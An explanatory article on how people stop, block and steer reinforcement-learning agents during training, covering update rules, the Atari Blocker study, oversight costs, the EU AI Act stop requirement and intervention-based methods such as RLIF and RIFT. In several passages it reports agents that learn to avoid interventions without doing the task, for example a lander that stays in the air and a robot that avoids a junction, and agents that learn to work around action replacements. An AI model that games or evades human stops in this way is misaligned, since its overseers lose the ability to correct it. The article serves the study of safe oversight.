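# Human intervention in reinforcement learning: stopping an agent and steering its policy without code

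## What a person can change while an agent is learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a road or a factory floor, and receives a numerical score for the result of each action. Over many attempts, it learns to favour the actions that lead to higher total scores.

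In the simplest arrangement, an engineer designs the scoring rule and the learning algorithm, starts the run and takes no further part in it. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes this as often infeasible, because real tasks are complex, good scoring rules are hard to write and some mistakes are dangerous to make even once. People therefore watch agents during training and intervene. An intervention is any human act that changes the agent's behaviour, or the signals it receives, while it is running. The simplest intervention is a stop, which ends or suspends the behaviour. Steering is more ambitious, because the person gives input about which behaviour they want.

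Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, trace the hope of steering a machine in ordinary language to Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that one might teach a machine as one teaches a child, and to John McCarthy's 1959 "Advice Taker", a system that could learn by being told. How much a person's intervention can change depends on what the learning algorithm does with it.

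### One learning step

The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook divides the agent's experience into time steps. At each step the agent observes a state, which is a description of its situation, and chooses one of the available actions. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. The learning algorithm then uses the reward to update the agent.

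One of the book's examples is a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. On a low battery it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and it gives each action a probability in each state. Action selection is the step that uses these probabilities to pick one action. A good policy collects a large total reward over the long run, and most formulations discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, so with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35 per cent of the same reward now.

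The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If an agent knew the correct Q-values for the best possible policy, it could pick the action with the highest value in each state. A learning agent has only estimates, some of them wrong, so it must also try actions that look worse. In a common scheme called ε-greedy selection, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

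### Two update rules

Once the reward has arrived, the algorithm corrects its estimate for the action just taken. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, uses this rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ × max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) )

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the correction. The target of the correction is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action, b, that the agent knows of in the new state. Rummery and Niranjan proposed an alternative in 1994, now known as Sarsa:

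Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

The only change is that a′ is the action the agent takes in the new state, whether or not it is the best one. The name is an acronym of the update's inputs: state, action, reward, state, action.

Suppose the can-collecting robot learns with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and its current estimates are 1 for searching on a low battery, 2 for searching on a high battery and 1 for waiting on a high battery. The robot searches on a low battery, runs flat, receives −3 and starts again with a high charge. Q-learning computes a target of −3 + 0.9 × 2 = −1.2 and moves the estimate for searching on a low battery halfway towards it, from 1 to −0.1. Sarsa gives the same result if the robot's next action is to search. If the robot explores by waiting instead, Sarsa's target is −3 + 0.9 × 1 = −2.1, and the estimate drops to −0.55.

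Over a whole training run, this difference can change how the agent behaves. Sutton and Barto compare the two rules on a grid where the shortest route to the goal runs along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start, and one action in ten is random. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest route, so the agent follows the edge and random moves occasionally send it over. Sarsa's estimates take those random moves into account, so it settles on a longer path away from the cliff and collects more reward during training. If the designer gradually reduces the randomness, both end up on the shortest route. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that with a fixed amount of randomness, Sarsa converges to the values of the exploring policy, not the optimal values.

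Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn about one policy while another chooses the actions. Its update contains no term for who chose the action, so it can also learn from actions a person chose. Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), notes that the method can use transitions from any data source, including logs of systems that do not learn, and Sutton and Barto mention human experts as one such source. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the policy that is choosing the actions. When a person picks the next action under Sarsa, that choice goes into the target, and the estimates move towards the value of the agent and person acting together.

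Off-policy learning is often slower and noisier than on-policy learning, and Q-learning is guaranteed to reach the optimal values only if every action in every state keeps receiving updates. If a supervisor never lets the agent near the cliff, the agent's estimates for that area remain untested.

Many agents learn without a table of Q-values. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, making actions that preceded high returns more probable. Actor-critic methods combine this kind of policy with a learned estimate of value. The standard forms of both learn from the same three kinds of signal as the two rules above.

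### Where a person's input enters

A standard update uses only states, actions and rewards, and has no input for human words. Sutton and Barto treat somebody yelling at the can-collecting robot as a negative reward. Suppose a bystander shouts "go and recharge" as the robot sets off to search on a low battery, and the designer has made a raised voice subtract 1 from the reward. With α = 0.5, the estimate for searching ends up 0.5 lower than it would otherwise have been. The estimate for recharging does not change, even though the bystander told the robot to recharge.

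There are better ways to intervene, but someone has to build them. Abel and colleagues treat the agent as a black box and put a program between it and the environment. A person can use that program to change the states the agent observes, the actions that reach the environment, the rewards that come back, or any combination of these. The agent cannot tell whether a change came from a person or from the environment. Najar and Chetouani sort methods by what the advice changes: the reward, the Q-values, the policy, or only the action taken at that moment, which they call decision biasing.

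The main kinds of input enter the learning step at different points. A spoken or written instruction must be translated into a state, an action or a reward before the update can use it. A suggested action enters at action selection, where it can replace the agent's own choice. A block stops the agent's chosen action before it reaches the environment, often replaces it with a safe one, and may carry a penalty. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a takeover as gaining partial or total control authority from the agent. During a takeover, the person's own actions go into the record from which the agent learns. A rating, called evaluative feedback in the literature, judges what the agent has just done and in the simplest design adds to the reward. A stop also follows the action. It ends the run early, and the algorithm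 can store it as a negative reward for the last state and action.

Translating words into signals an agent can use is called grounding, and working systems ground words in actions, rewards and observations. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) describes a driving agent that uses speech recognition and a language classifier to turn a passenger's voice instructions into actions the car can take. Another system in the survey converts natural-language feedback, along with simple binary feedback, into an immediate reward. A third, trained on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, receives written instructions alongside the screen image as part of its observations, and earns extra reward for completing them.

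Code input is a change made by programming, usually before a run or between runs, such as a new reward function, a constraint or an if-then rule. A programmer can change any part of the learner. The first implemented advice-taking system, a 1981 card-playing program, took its concepts and rules as LISP expressions. Later systems in Najar and Chetouani's survey accept rules of the form "if this condition holds, the Q-value of this action is at least 1", or raise and lower the value of an action by a fixed amount whenever a rule applies. Sutton and Barto advise against using the reward to tell an agent how to do a task. They suggest putting that knowledge into the initial policy or the initial value estimates, which someone who only has a button cannot change.

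Abel and colleagues observe that a hand-written reward function must give an accurate value to any state the agent might reach, whereas a person watching the agent can respond only to the states that occur.

The line between steering an agent with code and without it is not sharp, because a person who writes no code still depends on code that someone wrote earlier. Ratings need little of this code, since a good-or-bad signal is easy to connect. Corrections that name the right action need more, because the designer has to specify in advance which signal stands for which action. Research on human input sometimes uses a program in place of a live supervisor. Abel and colleagues had an informed person write such a program, reasoning that a live supervisor would have far too much work and could slow training to an unacceptable degree.

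### The claim in a strong and a weak form

A sceptic about human steering might argue that a person can only stop a learning agent, and that stopping it merely discourages one action in one state. A weaker sceptical claim is that people can give richer input, but that this input is hard to turn into lasting changes to the policy during learning.

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) study emergency stops, which they consider the simplest form of human supervision to deploy. Their algorithm stores a reward of −1 for a step that ends in a stop and 0 for every other step. This signal marks behaviour as unacceptable but does not show what the agent should have done instead.

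Penalising an agent's last action when a person presses stop may penalise the wrong behaviour. *Q-OIL* (2026), a study of takeovers, compares the moments when people took control from an agent with the moments when they did not. It finds that the agent's current action was about equally good in both, relative to the best action available, but that its progress had levelled off or reversed before the takeovers. People may press a stop button for the same reason, rather than because of the last action.

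In reinforcement learning in general, a person can do much more than stop an agent. An off-policy learner can learn from the actions a person takes during a takeover, and the driving agent follows voice instructions.

The European Union's AI Act treats the stop as a safety device. Article 14, in the European Commission's current text, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can, as appropriate and proportionate, interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The article does not specify what the system should learn from the interruption. The requirement does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products under Annex I. It left machinery, which includes many robots, to that sector's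 own rules.

In decision biasing, a person suggests an action to the agent. Najar and Chetouani point out that an agent that follows a suggestion does not store it as the right thing to do. The agent learns only from what happens next. For example, a can-collecting robot with a low battery might estimate the value of searching at 1 and of recharging at 0. If a person suggests recharging and the robot complies, it receives a reward of 0 and reaches the high-charge state. Q-learning then raises the estimate for recharging from 0 to 0.9, which is still below 1, so without another suggestion the robot would go back to searching. Following a second suggestion raises the estimate to 1.35, and the robot then prefers to recharge unprompted, provided that its other estimates don't change.

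In this case the reward function happens to favour what the person wants. If the designer had subtracted 3 points for every trip home, the first suggestion would have moved the estimate from 0 to −0.6, and the robot would have learned to avoid the action the person recommended. A designer can guard against this by letting suggestions change the Q-values or the policy directly, but must then specify in the code how much weight suggestions get relative to the reward.

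## How a stop or a block becomes a lesson for the agent

A stop or block usually changes the agent's Q-values because the designer attaches a penalty to it, whereas a suggestion that the agent simply follows adds nothing of its own to them. The agent proposes an action in its current state, and the person watching either stops the run or blocks the action before it reaches the environment. The software records a penalty in place of the reward, and the ordinary update rule lowers the value of that action in that state. The agent is then less likely to choose the action the next time it reaches that state.

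### Two stops at a junction

Suppose a delivery robot comes to a junction. Its estimates there are 5 for going forward, 4 for turning left, 1 for turning right and 0 for waiting. The person watching wants it to turn right. The robot follows its highest estimate and sets off forward, and the person presses stop. The penalty is −10, the learning rate is 0.5, and a stop ends the episode, which is one complete run of the task. Since no next state follows, the target of the update is the penalty alone:

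Q(junction, forward) ← 5 + 0.5 × (−10 − 5) = −2.5

The estimate for going forward drops from highest to lowest. The other three don't change, so the robot turns left on its next visit. A second stop lowers the estimate for turning left from 4 to −3, which leaves turning right, still at 1, with the highest estimate. If the estimate for turning right had started at −1, the robot would have tried waiting next, and the person would have needed to stop it a third time.

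A lower learning rate slows the process. At 0.1, the first stop lowers the estimate for forward only from 5 to 3.5, and the second lowers the estimate for left from 4 to 2.6, so the robot tries forward again. The person has to press stop six times before turning right has the highest estimate. A random exploratory move could shorten this, because a right turn that earned a good reward would raise the estimate for turning right.

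The penalty also spreads back to the step that brought the robot to the junction. With γ = 0.9, the best estimate at the junction adds 4.5 to Q-learning's target for that step before any stop, 3.6 after the first stop and 0.9 after the second. A robot that knows another route may therefore start to avoid the junction, which would prevent stops there but might not accomplish the task.

The last action before a stop may not be the one at fault, so *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robots in dexterous manipulation, penalises a fixed number of steps before each intervention, with the largest penalty on the last step. For example, if the penalty starts at 1 and halves with each step back, the last three steps would lose 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The method applies these penalties only for the first few interventions in an episode, so that frequent corrections do not outweigh the reward for completing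 the task.

The timing of the penalty can matter a good deal. *ROVE* (2026) trained a humanoid robot to erase a whiteboard, using data that included human takeovers. In one configuration, the robot succeeded 65 per cent of the time when the penalty came after the person's initial adjustments, but only 50 per cent when it came at the start of the takeover, because those adjustments were then mixed in with the examples of good recovery. This was a single task, but it suggests that two systems with the same stop button can learn quite different things from it if they apply the penalty at different times.

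### Ending the episode

Ending the episode can teach an agent even without a penalty. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a small electric car to follow its lane on a 250-metre stretch of road. The car's reward was its forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took control. An intervention cut off the reward the car would have collected further along, which lowered the value of the actions that led to the intervention. At the junction, a stop with a reward of 0 instead of −10 would have lowered the value of going forward from 5 to 2.5.

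This works only if the agent would gain reward by continuing. In Sutton and Barto's cliff grid, the agent loses a point with every step, so ending the episode early would spare it further losses. The designer would have to add a penalty for being stopped that is larger than what the agent would lose by finishing the task.

Safety drivers also intervene for reasons unrelated to the car's driving, such as when someone else wants to use the road. For such cases, Kendall and colleagues gave their driver an "undo" command that discarded the episode and restored the model to its state before the run.

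*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) describes a method in which an automatic rule compares each action the agent proposes with what a backup policy would do. If the proposed action looks too risky, the backup policy takes over and steers the agent to safety. The learning algorithm, however, receives data in which the agent entered a state with no exit and got a reward of −1, so the episode ends for the algorithm even though the machine may still be moving.

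Wagener and colleagues proved that if the algorithm nearly solves this altered task, the resulting policy is almost as safe as the backup policy, even without the intervention rule. However, the agent may never learn a good policy that passes through situations where the rule intervenes. Ordinary rewards in their analysis lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 the largest possible total is 100. If the best policy had a 1 per cent chance of triggering the rule, the learned policy could score up to 2 points below it under their guarantee, plus whatever the algorithm loses by solving the altered task imperfectly.

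### Substituting a safe action

Some machines cannot safely halt in the middle of a task, so the supervisor can instead replace the dangerous action with a safe one and let the run continue. In the scheme Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) describe in *Trial without Error*, the person sends a safe action to the environment, and a penalty replaces the reward that comes back.

Because the run continues, the value of the next state enters the target and can soften the penalty. If the person substitutes an action that leads to a state worth 10, the target for forward is −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1. The value of forward then falls from 5 to 2, whereas a stop that ended the episode would have lowered it to −2.5.

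With substitution, the designer must also choose what to record, because the agent chose one action and the environment responded to another. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sets out four options. The table applies them to the junction, assuming that the person replaces forward with right and that turning right earns 6 and completes the trip. The learning rate is still 0.5, but in this design the penalty of 10 is subtracted from the reward instead of replacing it.

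| What the algorithm records | Forward | Left | Right | Robot's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, with the reward of 6 | 5.5 | 4 | 1 | Forward |
| Forward, with 6 minus the penalty | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | Left |
| Right, with the reward of 6 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | Forward |
| Forward with the penalty, and right with 6 | 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 | Left |

If the robot records forward with the reward of 6, it learns the opposite of what the person meant, because it credits going forward with the success of the right turn. If it records only the right turn, its estimate for turning right improves, but it still prefers forward. If it records both, the estimates move in the directions the person would want, although the robot still tries left next.

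Krasowski and colleagues found that using only the penalty on the proposed action gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and that a constant penalty was enough. They compared the options on a simulated drone that had to hold its position, with five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. An automatic safety check acted as the supervisor.

Recording the substitute action made learning worse in the version that replaced unsafe actions outright. The effect was most prominent with PPO, an on-policy algorithm. But the substitutes here were random safe actions. A person who deliberately chooses the correct turn supplies better information, so the result is weak evidence of how useful a human substitute could be.

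### Removing the action

The supervisor can also refuse an action and make the agent choose again. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that contains lava pits, where the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −200 for falling into lava. When the agent tries to step into lava, the program between agent and environment blocks the action and returns the agent's current square with a reward of −200 or lower.

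With this design, the robot turns right at the junction within a single visit. The person blocks forward, so the robot stays at the junction, where the best estimate is 5. With γ = 0.9, the target is −10 + 0.9 × 5 = −5.5, and the estimate for forward drops to −0.25. The robot tries left, the person blocks that too, and the estimate for left drops to −1.2. The robot then turns right. The person has intervened twice, as before, but does not have to bring the robot back for another run.

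A stricter version, called action masking, prevents the agent from proposing forbidden actions by setting their probabilities to zero and scaling up the rest. If a mask covered forward and left, the robot would turn right on its first visit and incur no penalty. But its estimates for forward and left would remain at 5 and 4, so it would go forward if the mask were removed. Masking also requires access to the agent's action selection, and the permitted actions must be worked out before the agent chooses, so a person who reacts to each proposal with a button cannot supply the mask.

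A supervisor who removes actions may remove the best one by mistake. Abel and colleagues worked out how cautious a supervisor with imperfect knowledge has to be to avoid this. Suppose the supervisor's estimate of every action's value is off by at most β. The supervisor may then underestimate the best action by β and overestimate another by β, so the best action's estimate can be as much as 2β below the highest estimate. A supervisor who removes only actions whose estimates are more than 2β below the highest will therefore never remove the best one.

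The same rule limits the damage from the actions that remain. A permitted action can look at most 2β worse than the one that looks best. It may really be β worse than it looks, and the best action may be β better than it looks, so the agent can never take an action more than 4β worse than the best. If the supervisor at the junction could judge values to within half a point, no permitted action would be more than 2 points worse than the best.

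### Why the method works with any learning algorithm

The agent receives a block and its penalty only as a state and a reward. Every learning algorithm already takes these as input, so Abel and colleagues' program works with any of them. Q-learning lowers the Q-value of the blocked action, and a policy-gradient method makes the action less probable. An algorithm that plans with a model of the environment learns that the action leads back to the same state with a large penalty, and its plans then avoid that action.

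They tested this with several algorithms and programmed supervisors. In a simple ball-catching game, the supervisor blocked any move that would take the paddle over a speed limit, and the agent learned by a policy-gradient method. An unblocked agent, which instead received a large penalty for speeding, was performing almost as well after 400,000 actions, but its total reward over that period was about five times worse. In a simulated taxi task, the supervisor blocked the agent from dropping a passenger anywhere except at the destination. This helped Q-learning, and it helped a model-based planner even more because it removed a large set of pointless situations from the search.

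The generality has two drawbacks. The agent cannot query the person because it has no information that one is involved, and the person cannot choose the most useful moment to intervene without knowing how the agent explores.

Different algorithms can learn different policies when a human replaces an agent's actions. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, proved that some algorithms learn as though nobody had replaced their actions, while others learn to work around the replacements. This difference matters to designers who want an agent to ignore interruptions.

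### The Atari experiment

The best-known test of blocking with a live person is the 2017 study by Saunders and colleagues. They wanted an agent to learn a task without ever taking a catastrophic action, which they defined as one the overseer considers unacceptable under all circumstances. An agent that learns only from rewards cannot do this, because it must try a catastrophic action, or a similar one, before it learns to avoid it.

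The experiments used three Atari games and counted one outcome in each as a catastrophe. In *Pong*, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen; in *Space Invaders*, shooting the player's own defensive barriers; and in *Road Runner*, losing a life on the first level. The overseer could prevent each of these at the last moment without any skill at the game.

For the first 4.5 hours of training, the game ran slowly while Saunders or Sastry watched every frame and blocked catastrophic actions. In *Pong*, a blocked action was always replaced with "up", and in *Space Invaders* with the same move without firing. In *Road Runner*, the agent had to choose again. The team then trained an image classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set its threshold low, accepting that it would block some safe actions in order to miss fewer catastrophic ones. The Blocker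 then replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at full speed, and applied the same penalties.

Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the Blocker in place, there were none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders*, and the agents still learned to play well. In *Road Runner* the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but did not reach zero. The Blocker failed on situations unlike those in its training data. An earlier version had let through 0.002 deaths per frame, and 20 minutes spent correcting mistakes among 20,000 labelled frames brought the rate down to 0.0001.

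A comparison agent showed how much of this was due to the penalty. It had the same human overseer at first, but afterwards it received penalties without having its actions blocked. In *Pong* and *Road Runner* the penalty was larger than the total reward the agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe could never bring a net gain. In *Space Invaders* the algorithm cut every reward to +1 or −1, which made such a large penalty impossible. The agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one without oversight, but the rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the three games.

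One possible explanation was chance, since the agent sampled its actions from the policy's probabilities. The other was forgetting. A neural network stores all its Q-value estimates in shared parameters, rather than in separate cells as a table does, so thousands of updates from safe play can change its estimate for a dangerous action that the agent no longer tries.

To separate the effects of random action choice and continued learning, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the blocked *Pong* agent still attempted a catastrophe. With both present, it made 0.012 attempts per episode. When the agent kept learning but always took its most probable action, the rate was higher, at 0.079. With the learning rate set to zero, the rate was 0.003 with random choice and zero without it. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between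 one in a billion and 0.3 as learning continued.

This is good evidence of forgetting, although it comes from only one game. Switching off learning doesn't solve the problem for an agent that still has something to learn. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders says that a self-driving car that learned only from penalties would learn not to run people over, forget, and have to do it again to remember, for as long as training continued. The Atari scheme therefore never removes the Blocker. The Blocker can be reused with other agents. The one from *Pong* also stopped every catastrophe by differently built agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

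### What the watching costs

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human labour with a short formula:

C = t × ρ × N

The total time a person spends watching is C = t × ρ × N, where t is the time needed to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations the person must view for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic actions the classifier needs as examples. In *Pong*, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives 15,936 seconds, or a little over four hours.

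The ratio was that low because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. If the experiment had begun with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days without a break. At eight hours a day, that is 333 working days to teach a classifier one very simple rule. A better-behaved agent takes longer to supervise by this method because the person has to watch longer to see each catastrophe.

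The penalties can make examples scarce. In *Space Invaders*, the agent starts on the left. After a person blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and never went near the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for it to approach them would take 70 hours of labelling. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right.

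Dangers that appear late in a task are harder to deal with. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with many rooms, agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge to fall from. Watching that many frames would have taken a person at least a year.

### Attempts to reduce the cost

Later researchers worked on different terms of the formula. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tried to train the classifier from fewer examples. Their agent first learned to predict the environment and used those predictions to plan, which seems to have given the person a more useful mix of situations to label. After 2,000 labelled steps in a small grid world, the classifier made no errors on test data, while one trained on an ordinary agent's data was right 86 per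 cent of the time. With fewer labels, the gain was less consistent. After 750 steps, the new classifier missed 8 per cent of dangerous actions, while the ordinary one missed none.

*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reduced both the time per label and the number of labels. The person only had to mark contact with an obstacle as unsafe, which took about 0.1 seconds. To produce dangerous examples quickly, the researchers sometimes started the agent close to the obstacle and hid the environment's penalty for hitting it, so that the agent would not learn to avoid it too soon. Oversight took about three hours for the simpler simulated tasks and five for a four-legged walker.

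Their program also looked ahead in a learned model of the environment and replaced an action if the predicted path led into danger. It could therefore handle a puck that needed several steps to brake, for which a last-moment block would have come too late. But the look-ahead distance has to suit the task, so the designer still needs to know roughly how early the danger begins.

Another option is for the person to leave and the agent to call for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that a standard algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless, the share of steps on which the agent has to ask approaches zero over time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via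 Asking for Help* (2025) extended the result to agents that also have to earn rewards. These agents mostly follow an ordinary algorithm and ask for help in unfamiliar situations. The guarantee holds only if the agent can apply what it learns to similar situations, which the *Road Runner* classifier could not do well enough.

The newest robot systems automate the interventions. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a module that detects when a robot arm has stopped making progress and steers it towards a state from which earlier attempts had gone well. On five tasks, such as inserting a tube and folding a towel, humans controlled 14.6 per cent of steps, compared with 34.3 per cent in a standard system where an operator makes all the corrections. The average success rate was 88 per cent, compared with 81 per cent in the standard system.

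In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the module keeps learning along with the robot and withdraws its help at intervals to test what the robot can do alone. In the paper's five tasks, the human intervention rate was 0.77 per cent, compared with 54.03 per cent for the standard system, and the success rate was about 90 per cent, compared with 84 per cent.

These percentages measure how much a person intervenes, not how long they spend watching. In the *Pong* experiment, only one observation in 166 called for a block, and the labour went into looking at the other 165. Lin and colleagues keep human takeover as a safety override, so if someone has to watch continuously to use it, most of the labour in the formula remains.

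## What a stop signal does not tell the agent

Even if watching an agent took no effort, stopping it would give it little information about the task. At the junction, two stops ruled out two actions, but the robot turned right only because its existing estimates ranked that action next. An agent that learns only to avoid stops has no reason to prefer one permitted behaviour to another. In their study of emergency stops, Pronovost and colleagues worked out how large the set of permitted behaviours can be and what an agent does when nothing else guides its choice.

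### The behaviours that avoid every stop

Their analysis describes a policy by how often the agent takes each action in each state when it follows that policy. This is the policy's state-action visitation distribution:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ_t γ^t × Pr(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

Here γ is the discount factor, and 1 − γ makes all the shares add up to 1. If φ(s, a) is the probability that the person stops the agent when it takes action a in state s, the expected intervention rate is:

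I(d) = Σ_{s,a} d(s, a) × φ(s, a)

Each share adds to the rate in proportion to its size, so the rate is a linear function of the distribution.

Suppose a sorting arm always faces the same choice between a red, a green and a blue bin. The shares of its choices that go to each bin add up to 1, and all the possible combinations form a triangle. At each corner, the arm always chooses the same bin. If a person stops the arm whenever it reaches for the red bin, the intervention rate equals the red share. The rate is 1 at the red corner and 0 everywhere along the opposite side, which runs from "always green" to "always blue". Every mixture along that side avoids stops equally well, so the agent can't learn from the stops alone whether the person wants every parcel in the blue bin.

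With more states and actions, the triangle becomes a polytope, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its minimum on a face, which may be a corner, an edge, a larger side or the whole shape. The policies with the fewest interventions therefore make up one face of the polytope.

The size of the face depends on how strict the person is. If every state has one best action and the person stops all the others, only one policy remains. At the other extreme, the person stops only one bad action in one state. For an agent with 100 states and four actions in each, there are 4^100, or about 10^60, policies that always take the same action in the same state. That one stop removes a quarter of them.

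A large face does no harm if all the policies on it serve the person about equally well. Pronovost and colleagues therefore look at the largest difference in true reward (the reward for what the person actually wants) between any two distributions on the face. If that difference is at most ε, any method that finds a policy on the face comes within ε of the best one there. Suppose a parcel is worth 1 to the person in the blue bin and 0.9 in the green bin. Stops on the red bin are then informative enough, because the arm can lose at most 0.1 per parcel. If a green parcel is worth nothing, an arm that is never stopped may still be useless, because it could put every parcel in the green bin.

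Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues argue that a supervisor also gives feedback by not intervening. How much the agent can learn from this depends on how strict the supervisor is. An action that a strict supervisor allows is probably close to the best one available, whereas the agent can conclude only that an action was tolerable if the supervisor is lenient.

No rule for choosing among the permitted policies can make up for the missing information. Pronovost and colleagues proved that whenever the face contains at least two distributions, any rule that picks one of them will be wrong for some possible task. They compare the chosen distribution with another on the face and find a state and action that the two visit at different rates. The other distribution is then better for a task that rewards or penalises only that action in that state.

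Many learning algorithms do have a way of choosing, because they add a small bonus for entropy (randomness in the policy) to keep the agent exploring. As this bonus shrinks towards zero, an agent that avoids interventions behaves as if its task had only the permitted actions, all with a reward of zero. It makes its behaviour as random as it can without being stopped. The sorting arm would put half its parcels in the green bin and half in the blue one.

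### Learning from the timing of interventions

These results seem to rule out learning a task from interventions alone, but Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, had some success with it. Their method, also called RLIF, uses no task reward. An off-policy algorithm learns from the same rewards of −1 and 0 that Pronovost and colleagues use, with the −1 on the step before each intervention. In the notation above, the objective is:

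maximise E[ Σ_t γ^t × ( −φ(s_t, a_t) ) ]

Here E is the average over the runs that the policy produces. After intervening, the person can control the robot for a few steps. The algorithm also trains on those steps, but it does not assume that they are good examples. Luo and colleagues reason that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. For example, when a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, the braking is good evidence that the car had already made a mistake, even though it is a poor example of how to drive.

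The method relies on people intervening at the right moments, but in most of the experiments the supervisor was a program. It had one policy for choosing its own actions and a separate set of Q-values for judging the agent's, so it could judge well even if it performed poorly. It usually intervened when its own action looked better than the agent's by more than a set margin.

On a simulated two-legged walker, one such supervisor could score only about 20 on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. Agents that learned from its interventions scored 103 on average. The agents scored only 19 when the supervisor intervened at random, and 34 when it based its judgement on Q-values derived from a very weak policy.

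Luo and colleagues also tested the method with a human operator and a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and succeeded in all 20 test trials after six rounds of training that took 20 minutes. It learned to unfold a cloth with a 95 per cent success rate after seven rounds. These results fit the geometric analysis, because the operator intervened whenever the robot seemed to be performing poorly, not just when it was in danger. The robot also started with five imperfect demonstrations of each task, so it did not learn from the interventions alone.

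Luo and colleagues' own theory shows what a lenient supervisor costs. They proved a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ shortfall of the supervisor's better policy + δ × ε / (1 − γ)

The "better policy" is the better of the policy the supervisor acts on and the policy behind its judgements. The margin δ is how much worse an action must be before the supervisor intervenes, and ε now measures how often the learned policy departs from the supervisor's policies. Suppose γ is 0.99, so the largest possible total reward is 100, and the policies differ half the time. Tolerating a loss of 0.1 then adds up to 5 points to the shortfall, while tolerating a loss of 1 adds up to 50, which makes the guarantee very weak.

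### The lander that stays in the air

Pronovost and colleagues tested a lenient supervisor in *Lunar Lander*, a standard simulation in which a small spacecraft has to come down safely on a landing area. In one experiment, the supervisor was a program that stopped the craft according to its rate of descent and its height above the ground. Agents trained with RLIF learned to avoid the stops by staying away from the ground, so they did not land.

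The agents' behaviour also varied a lot between training runs, as expected if many different policies avoid stops equally well. In *Half Cheetah*, a simulation of a running animal, an agent trained in the same way bounced up and down and moved forward slowly.

Pronovost and colleagues' remedy is to start from a prior policy, which is the policy the agent has before it learns from interventions, and to penalise the agent for departing from it. They call the method Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning, or RIFT. Its objective adds one term to RLIF's:

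maximise E[ Σ_t γ^t × ( −φ(s_t, a_t) − ω × D_KL( π(s_t) ‖ π₀(s_t) ) ) ]

Here π is the new policy and π₀ the prior policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far apart their action probabilities are in a given state. It is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as the new policy favours actions that were unlikely under the prior policy. The weight ω sets how strongly this term pulls the new policy toward the prior one, and setting ω to zero gives RLIF.

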